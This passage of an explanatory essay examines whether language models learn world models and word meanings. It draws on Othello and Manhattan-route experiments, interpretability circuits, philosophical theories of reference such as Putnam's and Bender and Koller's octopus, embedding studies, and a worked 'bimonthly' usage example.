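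Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a sceptical objection. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet someone with the right knowledge could train a classifier to find them in its calculations. Few people would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello network's representation of the board is different because simple probes can read it, it resembles a real board, and changing it changes the network's moves. The last reason is the most persuasive, but it does not fully answer the sceptic, since changing the winds in a climate model also changes its forecast. An intervention can establish that a system uses a representation, but whether that use amounts to understanding depends on one's account of understanding.

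The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they had learned very similar features of the board. Because all seven were trained on the game, this is evidence about what such networks can learn from lists of moves, not about what an ordinary chatbot represents.

### A map with impossible streets

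A network can pass the usual tests for a world model and still have a bad one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random, with no representation of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

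Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. If two routes through a city end at the same junction and have the same destination, a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. They call this compression. If two routes end at different junctions, some continuations may be possible from only one of them, and the network should accept these only after the route that ends there. They call this distinction.

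They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 junctions, into lists of compass directions, each beginning with the starting point and destination. They trained one network on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random routes.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds current junction | Compression | Distinction (differences detected) |
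|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

When the network trained on shortest routes was given new pairs of places, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. But it seldom treated two routes to the same junction as equivalent, even though a probe could usually identify which junction the network had reached.

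Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not otherwise work. The map from the network trained on random routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether a network with a good map could have produced this through occasional errors, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

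Because of its bad map, the network trained on shortest routes handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced each turn with a random legal one 1 per cent of the time, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes contained about 40 symbols on average, so about a third of journeys of that length would include at least one detour, and the network apparently failed on most of them.

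The compression and distinction scores probably exaggerate how bad the maps were. For compression, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the network failed if it gave any turn in them a probability below 1 per cent after the other route. If each continuation had 40 turns and a network wrongly gave one turn in 1,000 such a low probability, with independent errors, it would pass only 30 per cent of the time (0.999^1,200).

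Training on shortest routes can also make a network give a low probability to a legal turn away from the destination. The distinction test counts this as a sign that the street is missing from the network's map, though it may only reflect which routes the network learned to produce. That explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random routes, which also had impossible streets in its map. The reconstructed maps and the failures after detours are therefore better evidence than the scores.

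Some networks do pass the compression test, however. Li and colleagues' Othello network trained on random games scored 98 per cent, while their network trained on about 112,000 tournament games scored zero. When the researchers randomly replaced a tenth of each network's moves with other legal ones, the network trained on random games still produced legal games 97 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the tournament network. The random-game network had far more training data, but that may not be the main reason it did better. The taxi network trained with simulated traffic had ten times as many routes as the one trained on shortest routes, and its map was no better. Random games and random routes contain many unusual positions, which a network can't handle by learning only what people usually do.

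### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models. Each tier involves a different kind of connection, and for each one Beckmann and Queloz look for an internal mechanism that could make that connection. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out the calculations inside a network.

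*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity, or "feature", in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can control what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the feature never reaches that strength by itself. The researchers found the feature using a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, and there is dispute among researchers about how reliably this method separates real features from statistical artefacts.

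*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts to form facts. Parts of a language model respond to one active feature by activating others, so "Golden Gate Bridge" can activate "in San Francisco". The facts can also change while the model is running, as when the Othello network updates its board. The updating is the more convincing example, because a fixed link between a bridge and a city could be just an entry in a table.

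*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. Its mechanism is a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a general procedure. Beckmann and Queloz's best example is a small network that learned to add.

### Two ways to add

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. This happened only when training penalised large weights, which put solutions that stored every sum separately at a disadvantage.

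The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turns each number into a position on a circle and combines two positions using the standard formulas for adding angles. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *k* is how many times faster than the basic rate the angle turns. For the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so every term equals 1, the highest possible value. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998 for 55 + 71, almost as much as 13. With *k* = 40, it would score −0.61. The network combines five values of *k*, so that wrong answers that do well at one do badly at others.

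This procedure works for all 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, including pairs the network wasn't trained on. The network therefore does much more than a table like LOOK-UP, but it still can't add with a different modulus.

Large language models add ordinary numbers in a less unified way. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 uses several mechanisms at once to calculate 36 + 59. One estimates the answer at about 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third computes that its last two digits are 95. Together they produce 95. The first two could be enough, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

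The rule for the last digit is exact, and schoolchildren use it too. An evaluator who knows that a model combines this rule with an estimate can predict where it might fail. If the estimate were off by more than five, the model could choose a number with the right last digit and the wrong tens digit. The circuit for modular addition would not be expected to make that kind of error. So even if two systems both get the same hundred sums right, an evaluator could have reason to predict different results for them on the next thousand.

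Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, with little central control. Some carry out general procedures, while others reproduce training text or rely on superficial associations. Even the Othello network has narrow rules for particular squares, and components that track how far the game has gone and favour moves common at that stage.

### How much a mechanism must explain

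Finding a good mechanism in a model doesn't show that the mechanism usually determines the model's answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The researchers found a circuit that handles a syllogism's logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to its content can override the circuit. The models were less likely to accept an argument that some apples are "institutions" than one that all apples are fruits, although both were valid.

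An overall score may barely show such a problem. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 syllogisms. Judging by plausibility gives the right answer in 900 of them and the wrong answer in the other 100. A model that relies only on plausibility will score 90 per cent. A model with a logical circuit that prevails over plausibility in half of those 100 will score 95 per cent. The two models differ by only five points on the whole test, but on the 100 syllogisms where logic and plausibility conflict, they score 0 and 50 per cent. To find out how much a mechanism contributes, evaluators need cases where it and the shortcuts would give different answers.

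Researchers can also switch a mechanism off, which is called ablation. If accuracy falls, the mechanism was contributing, but if it doesn't, another mechanism may have produced the same answers. A model with two complete methods of addition could lose either one without making a mistake. Nanda and other colleagues avoided this problem in the small addition network by testing the circuit and the memorised answers separately. At various points in training, they switched off the circuit to measure how well the network did from memory alone, then switched off everything else to measure how well it did with only the circuit. These measurements also showed that the circuit had formed before accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect, and that the final improvement came as the network lost its memorised answers.

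Separating every mechanism in a large model is much harder, but researchers can do it roughly. Merullo and colleagues removed weights that affect a model's predictions on only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly kept its ability to reason logically. This suggests that models reason partly with mechanisms they use on many inputs, though it does not show that any particular answer came from those mechanisms.

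The philosophers Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026) propose that an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the system's behaviour and the system uses it in a way that explains the system's success. This standard excludes information that a probe can find but the model doesn't use. It sets no threshold for how much of the success the state must explain, and no single percentage would suit every claim. One clear case is enough to show that a network can learn a principle, but to say that a model understands logic, an evaluator would need to show that its logical circuit usually determines the answer when plausibility favours a different one.

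People also use shortcuts, so it would be unfair to require a model to use only the best mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. An evaluator could test how reliably people do this by giving people and models the same conflicting syllogisms, with the same time and instructions to judge only the logic.

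## What it is to grasp the meaning of a word

A system can judge whether a syllogism about apples is valid without knowing what "apple" means, because replacing "apple" with another noun throughout would not change the argument's validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) describes the philosopher Diego Marconi's view that someone who knows a word has two abilities. *Inferential competence* is knowing how the word relates to other words, for example that every horse is an animal. *Referential competence* is knowing which things in the world the word applies to. It allows a speaker to call a horse "horse", or to look in a drawer and say whether it contains any spoons.

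Someone can be able to draw inferences from a word without being much good at matching it to objects, or the reverse. A zoologist who has only read about manatees knows that they are mammals and eat plants, but she might not recognise one in the water. A boatman who has lived among manatees all his life recognises them at once, though he may believe they are fish. After a brain injury, some patients can't match words to objects but still draw the right inferences, and others have the opposite problem. According to *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence*, a review of this evidence, the brain may handle the two abilities with partly different systems.

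*Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) compares a model trained only on text to a person who knows something about what "aardvark" means but couldn't point to an aardvark.

### Relying on people who know better

Most people have gaps in their referential competence. Hilary Putnam's example is a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech and knows only that both are large trees. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", her sentence is false, but it would be true if "beech" meant only what she had in mind, a large tree. Putnam concluded that she means beech by "beech" because other people in her community can tell the trees apart, and she uses the word for whatever they use it for. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

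Putnam thought that competent speakers must know a word's stereotype, a simplified description of a typical example. The stereotype for "tiger" includes being striped and fierce. Someone who believed that manatees were household appliances would not be referring to manatees when they used the word "manatee".

Tyler Burge extended the point beyond words for kinds of tree or animal. He imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The patient tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis, so he must have meant arthritis by "arthritis" all along. Burge then imagines a community that uses the word for a wider range of ailments, including some in the thigh. There, the same man with the same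 pains and history would have said something true, and he would not have been talking about arthritis.

A person can use a word to refer to something without knowing precisely what the word means. Nearly every English speaker means elm by "elm", but many could only guess if they had to sort elm leaves from beech leaves. A model could therefore know more about a word than most people who use it. But according to some critics, a model might state exactly how an elm differs from a beech and still refer to nothing when it produces the word "elm".

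### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They use *form* to refer to any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use *e* to communicate, such as a wish to have the window opened. They define understanding an expression as working out *i* from *e*.

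"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, though it could not pick out a coconut or a rope. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer.

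The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. Therefore a language model can't learn meaning from its training.

The argument depends most on the third premise. To support it, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then asking it to run one. The meaning of a program is the way it turns inputs into outputs, and the model has never seen a program run. They admit that the task is unfair because the training data lack what the model would need, and say that this is their point. Some of their colleagues objected that shared code includes tests stating which output a program should give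 for a certain input. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves alone, and it learned to represent the board. This is evidence against the strongest reading of this premise, because it shows that a learner can recover some of the structure behind a set of symbols from the symbols alone. But the network could not have learned from the lists which wooden object is an Othello board, so the premise is much more plausible for referential competence than for inferential competence.

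Recent chatbots count against the prediction that the octopus will eventually give itself away. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, for help against a bear, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. Bender and Koller argued that no amount of text would be enough, because people constantly have new things to communicate and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that it can only memorise. They also considered programs that learn to translate from unpaired texts in two languages. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, it would follow from their argument that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic could say the same of any other task that a text-only model mastered, and then no success would count against the conclusion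 that such models don't understand.

### Meaning as a network of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue for conceptual role theory, the view that a word's meaning consists mainly in its relations to other concepts. They treat reference to objects as an optional part of a word's role, so a word can have meaning without it. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. The meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like and mainly on relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. A country could make stamps of clear glass, or sell them online as codes, and people would still call them stamps because someone pays for them and uses them to get a letter delivered.

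A model could learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained on text arranged colour words much as colours are arranged in perception. In another, models could match their words to real perceptions after only a few examples. An octopus with a similar network of concepts might need to see only a few of the islanders' objects to work out some of the others.

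Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that the same pattern of relations can fit many subjects. The rules for "and" let one infer "A and B" from "A" and "B", and either part from "A and B". An electronic switch that turns on only when both inputs are on has the same structure, but it doesn't mean "and". They also imagine a language, English*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistical patterns, a model would learn the same parameters from either, so its parameters can't determine which language it is using.

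A network of relations among thousands of words fits far fewer subjects than one rule does, so a single switch is a weak comparison. It is also hard to see how people could mean very different things and still produce the same texts. If "rain" meant bread, "umbrella" and "puddle" would need new meanings, and so would most other words. But some differences in meaning would not show up in the text. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid called "water" looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets would have said the same things about "water" while referring to different liquids. Relations among concepts did not determine what these people were referring to, so it would be odd to fault a model because its parameters don't determine it either.

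### Meaning inherited from other people

On Putnam's view, the speakers refer to different liquids because their words have different histories. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this idea to language models. Suppose Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads one sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. He can refer to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be saying anything, because their marks would have no such connection to Peano.

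Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training data are more than bare form because people had used those words to refer to things. Whether the model's own words refer then depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses them, as Luke does and the ants don't. They know of no decisive argument either way. To show that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to converse fairly normally, most people would accept that his words referred to things outside. The example is persuasive about Izzy, but people may accept it so readily because he is a human being with wishes of his own.

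Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model lacks such wishes and intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, even though her sentence is true if "bat" means a cricket bat, so what she intended must help determine what she said. If a model has no intentions, nothing determines whether its "bat" means the animal or the cricket bat. Users supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call *ersatz meaning* by reading the output as if a competent speaker had written it.

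Defenders can also look for meaning entirely outside the speaker. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) rejects the idea that a system's internal computation determines what its words are about. On one version, a name refers to whatever was the main source of the information about it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if most of the training text using the name "Muhammad" was about a famous boxer, a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

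The argument from intentions depends on models having none, and the evidence for that is less secure. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that training teaches a model only to predict pieces of text, so any intentions it has must concern prediction. Like Murray Shanahan's argument that a text predictor can't know anything, this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of inference the "Redescription Fallacy". The criticism does not show that models have intentions, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave the matter open. They suggest that an implicit intention to use words as others do might be enough, and warn against demanding more of a model than of a child.

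An evaluator can test much of a model's knowledge of words without settling the dispute over whether their meaning belongs to the model or comes from its readers. If a model writes that elms are a kind of fish, the sentence is false on any ordinary reading either way.

### Training on pictures as well as text

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. Many chatbots now also learn from images paired with captions, so the second premise is false of them. Bender and Koller accept that such a system could learn meaning to the extent that the added data represent what people want to communicate. They argue that a model given text and photographs separately, however, would not learn to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Paired data can give a model some referential competence, which an evaluator can test by showing the model new photographs of manatees.

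Pictures help less with abstract words such as "justice", and their captions can pass on people's mistakes. If the people who wrote the captions couldn't tell an elm from a beech, a model trained on those captions might not learn to either. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on several kinds of data match human judgements better than text-only models do, but still lack knowledge of the goals behind people's words and of how their own actions would change a situation.

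Bender and Koller cite evidence about children against learning from form alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording on television. But television supplies pictures along with speech, so if this evidence applied to machines, it would also count against learning from captioned images. It may not apply, since a model can learn from far more examples than a child and need not learn in the same way.

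Pictures could still matter even if meaning lies in inference. Robert Brandom's strong version of that view counts the situations and consequences connected with a claim as part of its meaning. Seeing a manatee surface, for example, is one situation in which a speaker may say "There's a manatee." *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that models trained on images could fit this version. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection would remain, because images don't obviously supply intentions.

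### How a model represents words

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers. It starts with a *static embedding*, which is the same wherever the word occurs, and combines this with information from the surrounding text to produce a *contextualised embedding*, which differs from one use to the next. The static embedding might be little more than a label, with all information about meaning added from context. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) tested this possibility in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*.

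The researchers took the 50,265 static embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, each a list of 768 numbers, and used a standard procedure to sort them into 200 clusters of nearby points. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly because these contained symbols or fragments of words, and judged that 67 of the remaining 126 clearly grouped words by meaning. One cluster contained words for family members, another contained words for body parts, and a third contained words such as "smell", "scent" and "aroma".

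Judging clusters by eye is risky, because people are good at finding a theme in almost any list. Grindrod and Grindrod therefore used ratings that people had given to thousands of words for five properties, including how pleasant a word is and how concrete. They asked whether the ratings in a cluster could have come from a random set of words of the same size. The probability of a particular set of ratings is

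*P* = *m*! / (*C*₁! × … × *C*ₖ!) × *p*₁^*C*₁ × … × *p*ₖ^*C*ₖ

where *m* is the number of rated words in the cluster, *C*₁ to *C*ₖ are the numbers of them in each of *k* rating bands, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the shares of all rated words in those bands. One cluster had 340 rated words, such as "horrible" and "disgusting". About 79 per cent of them were in the three least pleasant bands, compared with 18 per cent of all rated words. *P* was about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, far lower than for any of 100,000 random sets.

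| Property | Clusters with an improbable pattern |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Resemblance between sound and meaning | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

Chance can't explain these totals, because at a threshold of 0.00005, 1,000 comparisons (200 clusters times five properties) should produce only about 0.05 false positives. A cluster may still reflect something that merely correlates with the property. Grindrod and Grindrod doubt the result for sound and meaning, which might come from word length. They also discount two of the six taboo clusters because each had only one rated word.

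The study is good evidence that the static embeddings of this model contain information about meaning. It is weaker evidence that language models need such a store, because the researchers did not test the model with that information removed. The information is also coarse. "Medication" and "bacteria" are in one cluster, and a cluster of trees would capture only what Putnam's speaker already knows, that elms and beeches are trees.

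Researchers can get finer information by measuring along a chosen direction. In *semantic projection*, they draw a line from the embedding of "small" to that of "big" and see how far along it other words fall. If *s*, *b* and *w* are the embeddings of "small", "big" and the word of interest, its position is

(*w* − *s*) · (*b* − *s*) / |*b* − *s*|²

which is 0 for "small" and 1 for "big". Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "small" at (1, 2), "big" at (5, 4), "mouse" at (2, 2) and "elephant" at (5, 3). "Mouse" would score 0.2 and "elephant" 0.9. A line from "safe" to "dangerous" could put the same animals in a different order. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2022 study by Grand and colleagues, which found that embeddings capture gradual scales of both kinds. This is knowledge of how animals compare, which a single measure of similarity between words would miss. But a model that orders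 animals correctly by size may still not know where people stop calling an animal big.

### Words without a single meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that a model represents "bat" in the same way whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true of static embeddings, but a contextualised embedding of "bat" can differ between "the bat flew off" and "the bat broke". "Bat" is also an easy case for an evaluator, because its two meanings are unrelated and it is usually clear from the sentence which one applies.

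Many words are instead *polysemous*, meaning they have several related senses. "Word" is one of them. The question "How much wood would a woodchuck chuck if a woodchuck could chuck wood?" contains thirteen words if repetitions count and nine if they don't. An evaluator who accepts only thirteen will mark nine wrong, though it is a reasonable answer.

She could avoid that problem by specifying the sense, but this is harder when there is no clear boundary between senses. "Paper" can mean a material, a sheet of it, a student's essay or a scientific article. In "She dropped her paper in a puddle and had to rewrite it", the word refers to both the sheets and the essay. Suppose one dictionary gives essays and articles a single sense and another separates them. If a model confuses these two uses in 12 of 100 sentences and gets everything else right, it will score 100 per cent by the first dictionary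 and 88 per cent by the second. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, whether the model counts as knowing the word depends on which dictionary is used, even though neither is wrong.

Context can also change what a word correctly applies to, even within one sense. A 130-centimetre five-year-old is tall for his age but short for a person. Some philosophers, known as contextualists, think that nearly every word varies in this way. Contextualised embeddings suit that view, since a model need not divide a word's uses into a fixed number of senses. An evaluator who wants a score still has to decide how much two uses can differ before they count as different meanings.

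Experts can't always decide which answers are correct. Putnam would let chemists decide what "water" refers to, but Noam Chomsky pointed out that some liquids people call "water" contain less H₂O than tea, which they don't call water. An evaluator could instead ask many people about each case and score models against the spread of their answers. If seven out of ten people accepted a printed barcode as a postage stamp, a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.7 would match them well. On a test with one right answer per question, the same model would lose marks for its uncertainty, whichever answer was marked correct.

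## Whether models track word meanings more precisely than their users

Anyone who claims that language models track word meanings more precisely than their users must choose a standard for the comparison, as an evaluator does when she scores a model against the spread of people's answers. The standard could be the definition that experts give, what one speaker meant on one occasion, or how a community uses the word, including how its members split when they disagree.

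A word's technical meaning, its ordinary meaning and what a particular speaker means by it can all differ. To a botanist, a tomato is a fruit. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that it was a vegetable for tax purposes. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the court thought the law should follow ordinary meaning and not botany. A man who texts his wife "we need vegetables" may mean only frozen peas, and she could not learn that from either definition.

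### One hundred users of "bimonthly"

Suppose 100 people use the same AI model to manage their calendars, and each asks for "bimonthly" meetings for a year. Of these users, 55 mean every two months and want 6 meetings, while 45 mean twice a month and want 24. The model has learned this split exactly, but each user assumes that everyone uses the word the way she does.

An evaluator can compare the model with its users by using the Brier payment, which rewards a forecast for being close to the truth. She asks for the probability that the next user will take "bimonthly" to mean every two months. The model's forecast is 0.55, which earns about 75 cents on average. A user certain that the word means every two months would earn an average of 55 cents, and one certain that it means twice a month would earn 45. The model therefore describes usage better than any of the 100 people.

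But the model also has to schedule the meetings. If it has only the word to interpret, it does best by always choosing "every two months", which is right for 55 per cent of users, whereas each user knows which meaning she intended. Choosing at random in proportion to usage would be worse, at 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 per cent.

Judging the model by an expert definition gives a different result. Suppose the users work for a company whose style guide defines "bimonthly" as every two months. A model that follows the guide is always right by that standard, but it still gives 45 people 18 fewer meetings than they wanted.

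| Standard | Model | User who means twice a month |
|---|---|---|
| Expert definition (the style guide) | Right | Wrong |
| Usage | Expects 75 cents | Expects 45 cents |
| What each user meant | Right for 55% of users | Right about herself |

The limit of 55 per cent applies only when the model is given the word alone. If 90 per cent of people who write "bimonthly payroll" mean twice a month, a model that uses the word "payroll" as context can interpret 90 per cent of cases correctly. It could also get every case right by asking each user which meaning they intend. An evaluator who tests how well models recover a speaker's meaning therefore has to decide how much context to supply and whether to allow questions.

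### The argument from exposure

The main argument for the claim concerns *public meaning*, the meaning that a word has in a community whatever one speaker has in mind:

1. Usage fixes a word's public meaning, together with the experts to whom other speakers defer.
2. A large language model has seen more usage than any speaker.
3. Training fits the model to that usage.
4. Therefore the model represents public meaning more precisely than any speaker does.

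Putnam's elm example and Burge's arthritis example support the first premise, since in each a speaker uses a word whose meaning they only partly know. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, defends a stronger version that leaves out the experts. Following the linguist Witold Mańczak, he defines language as everything that people say and write, and treats frequency of use as its main organising principle. On this view, a rule is a frequent pattern, an exception is a rare one, and an error that becomes frequent enough turns into a new norm.

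Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, relied on the second premise in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), an insurance case before the Eleventh Circuit. He noted that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had trained on 400 to 500 billion words, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. A person who took in 30,000 words a day for 60 years would meet about 660 million, roughly a six-hundredth of the lower figure.

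The third premise follows from how developers train these models. Training penalises a model by −log₂ *p* bits when it gave probability *p* to the word that came next. If "bimonthly" means every two months in 55 per cent of the passages where the next word depends on it, a model that gives that reading probability *p* has an average penalty of

−0.55 log₂ *p* − 0.45 log₂(1 − *p*)

The model's average loss is lowest, at 0.993 bits, when it gives the more common reading a probability of 0.55, which is how often that reading occurs. A model that gave it a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.58 bits, so training pushes the probability back towards 0.55.

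### Objections to the premises

Even a complete record of usage does not settle what someone means on a particular occasion. *The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) gives the example of a person carrying something heavy who looks at you and calls out "door!" You could know exactly which objects are doors, reply "yes, it is", and fail to realize that the person wants you to open it. Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish conventional meaning, which concerns relations within the language, from referential meaning and from pragmatic meaning, which includes what the speaker wants. They think critics of language models go wrong by treating understanding as one thing that a system either has or lacks. Defenders of the exposure argument can accept the distinction and limit their conclusion to conventional meaning, but they then give up any claim about what a user meant, which is usually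 what the user cares about.

The Making Science Public blog post *Polysemy, pragmatics and puppetry* (2026) makes a more radical objection. It draws on a 1971 chapter in which the sociologist Lawrence Wieder argued that people work out meanings together in a situation, where others can correct them and they can lose face, rather than looking up stored meanings. The post's example is a man who sees a sign for a meeting of the Origami Society and says he thought they had folded. On this view, a model's training text preserves the results of such exchanges but not the process. The post concludes that language models cannot take part in the process, which seems too strong. A model cannot lose face, but users can correct it. If a user asks for bimonthly meetings for a year and the model schedules six, she can reply that she wanted 24, and the model can use her correction for the rest of the conversation.

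The first premise also combines two standards for what a word means, majority usage and deference to experts, which can conflict. If most people started to say that they had arthritis in the thigh, they would be right by majority usage but wrong if we defer to their doctors. Training gives more weight to more frequent usage, and medical textbooks are a tiny part of the text. But people also leave evidence of deference in what they write, for instance when they report that a doctor corrected them, so a model could learn whose usage to follow for which words. Experiments are needed to show how well models do this.

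Critics of the second premise object that a model sees words without the things they refer to. Sahlgren and Carlsson reply by imagining that the octopus in the story has also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and learned from 20 years of web traffic. It still could not recognise a bear, but it might well describe one accurately and suggest how to fend it off with sticks. This reply supports the premise for relations between words but not for the ability to pick out objects, at least for models trained only on text. Newsom noted that models also miss speech that nobody puts online. He worried that this would leave out poorer and rural communities in particular, though he added that dictionary editors also work from published material.

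The third premise can fail where usage differs between places. Suppose the 100 users come from two regions, with 50 in each. In one region 45 use "bimonthly" to mean every two months, and in the other only 10 do. The total is still 55, but a model that reports 55 per cent is wrong by 35 points in both regions. In the first region, its forecast would earn 79 cents on average. A resident who wrongly assumed that everyone there meant every two months would earn more, 90 cents on average.

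Merriam-Webster lists three senses of "toboggan": a sled, a sharp decline, and, chiefly in the American South and Midland, a stocking cap. When Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, it gave only the sled. A model can avoid this mistake if it can tell from the conversation where the user comes from, and Newsom concluded that people should include such context in their questions.

Finally, the models people talk to have had further training after they learned to predict text. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) measured how much this training can change a model's judgements. They asked models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 invented insurance disputes, each of which depended on how ordinary speakers would understand a term in the policy. For each of four models, the table gives the number of disputes in which it answered yes, before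 and after developers tuned it to follow instructions.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 80 | 0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 28 | 59 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 39 | 131 |

In 84 of the disputes, most people thought the policy covered the loss. Before tuning, the smaller Llama found coverage in nearly that many, and afterwards in none. Gemma went from finding it in far too few to far too many. The third premise describes the training before tuning, so it does not establish how the tuned models behave. But the untuned models were not reliable guides to usage either, and the two models closest to people's judgements, GPT-4 and the large Llama, had both been through later training.

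### How well people know their own language

Whether a model judges word usage better than its users also depends on how well the users judge it, and there is evidence that they do so poorly. Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about animals and half about American politicians. A typical question was whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each participant answered 36 such questions about one animal or politician, answered them all again, and guessed each time how many people out of 100 would agree.

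People gave the same answer both times on 88 per cent of questions, so they were not just guessing. The researchers then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that adds a group only when the data justify it. They estimated that a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of variants was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, for example, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

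The participants did not notice this variety. They tended to guess that about two-thirds of people would agree with them, whether almost nobody did or four-fifths did. If only 20 per cent of people shared someone's answer, that person would typically overestimate its popularity by more than 40 percentage points. A model could estimate agreement better than the participants did without being very accurate.

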